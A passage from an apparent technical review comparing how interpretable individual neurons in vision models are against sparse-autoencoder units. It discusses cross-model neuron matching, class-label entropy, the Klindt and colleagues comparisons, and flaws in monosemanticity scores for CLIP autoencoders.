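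Zhou and Klindt also tested whether ordinary neurons that are more interpretable have better counterparts elsewhere, as they should if interpretable neurons are those that have isolated one feature. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a small DINOv2 model, and correlated each neuron's interpretability score with the strength of its best match in another model. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons, which fits the results for Rosetta Neurons. It was also positive between two macaque monkeys, but not statistically significant.

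### Class labels of autoencoder units

If autoencoders separate unrelated features, their units might have fewer classes among their top images than neurons do. There is little direct evidence for this. Lim and colleagues used label entropy to sort the 49,152 units of an autoencoder trained on CLIP, not to compare them with CLIP's neurons. The uninterpretable high-entropy units mentioned earlier show that separating activity into sparse units doesn't guarantee that each unit's top images come from only a few classes.

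The closest comparison that uses labels is in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023). They grouped the responses of 256 neurons in an early part of a ResNet50 into clusters and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. They then gave a program the nine images that most excited a neuron or direction, and the program had to choose which of two other images also strongly excited that neuron or direction. It chose by colour, visual similarity or class label.

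The directions were more predictable than the neurons in all three versions, but the advantage was largest for colour and smallest for labels. This makes sense in an early layer, where few neurons respond to classes. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions were more interpretable than neurons in untrained networks, so the difference doesn't have to come from features the network learned.

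Studies without class labels report much larger differences. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores units of CLIP by the similarity of the images that activate them. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best autoencoder unit scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When people chose the more focused of two sets of images, their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time.

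The comparison is unfair to the original units for two reasons. Most are coordinates of the residual stream, so nobody would expect them to be pure. The score also rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so an average photograph gets a weight of about 0.5 if the coordinate varies evenly around zero. With 50,000 photographs, the pairs among such a coordinate's top 100 would make up less than 0.01% of the total weight. Even if all 100 showed ladybirds, the score would barely differ from the similarity of random photographs. An autoencoder unit is zero for most photographs, so only the images that activate it affect its score.

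The score also depends on the image encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score is inflated when the encoder places all images close together, which makes unrelated photographs look similar. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows the images that most excite each unit instead of using a score. The original units respond to mixed content, while autoencoder units respond to single attributes such as blond hair or a water background. The examples are convincing, but the researchers selected them for their relevance to particular tasks.

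A fair test would compare the class counts of hidden MLP neurons with those of autoencoder units from the same layer, using the same photographs and list length. Even then, lower counts for the autoencoder units wouldn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder had removed superposition. A large autoencoder could replace one dog neuron with 120 units, one for each breed. The label-based index would rise from 0.32 to 1, even though the dog neuron never mixed unrelated features.
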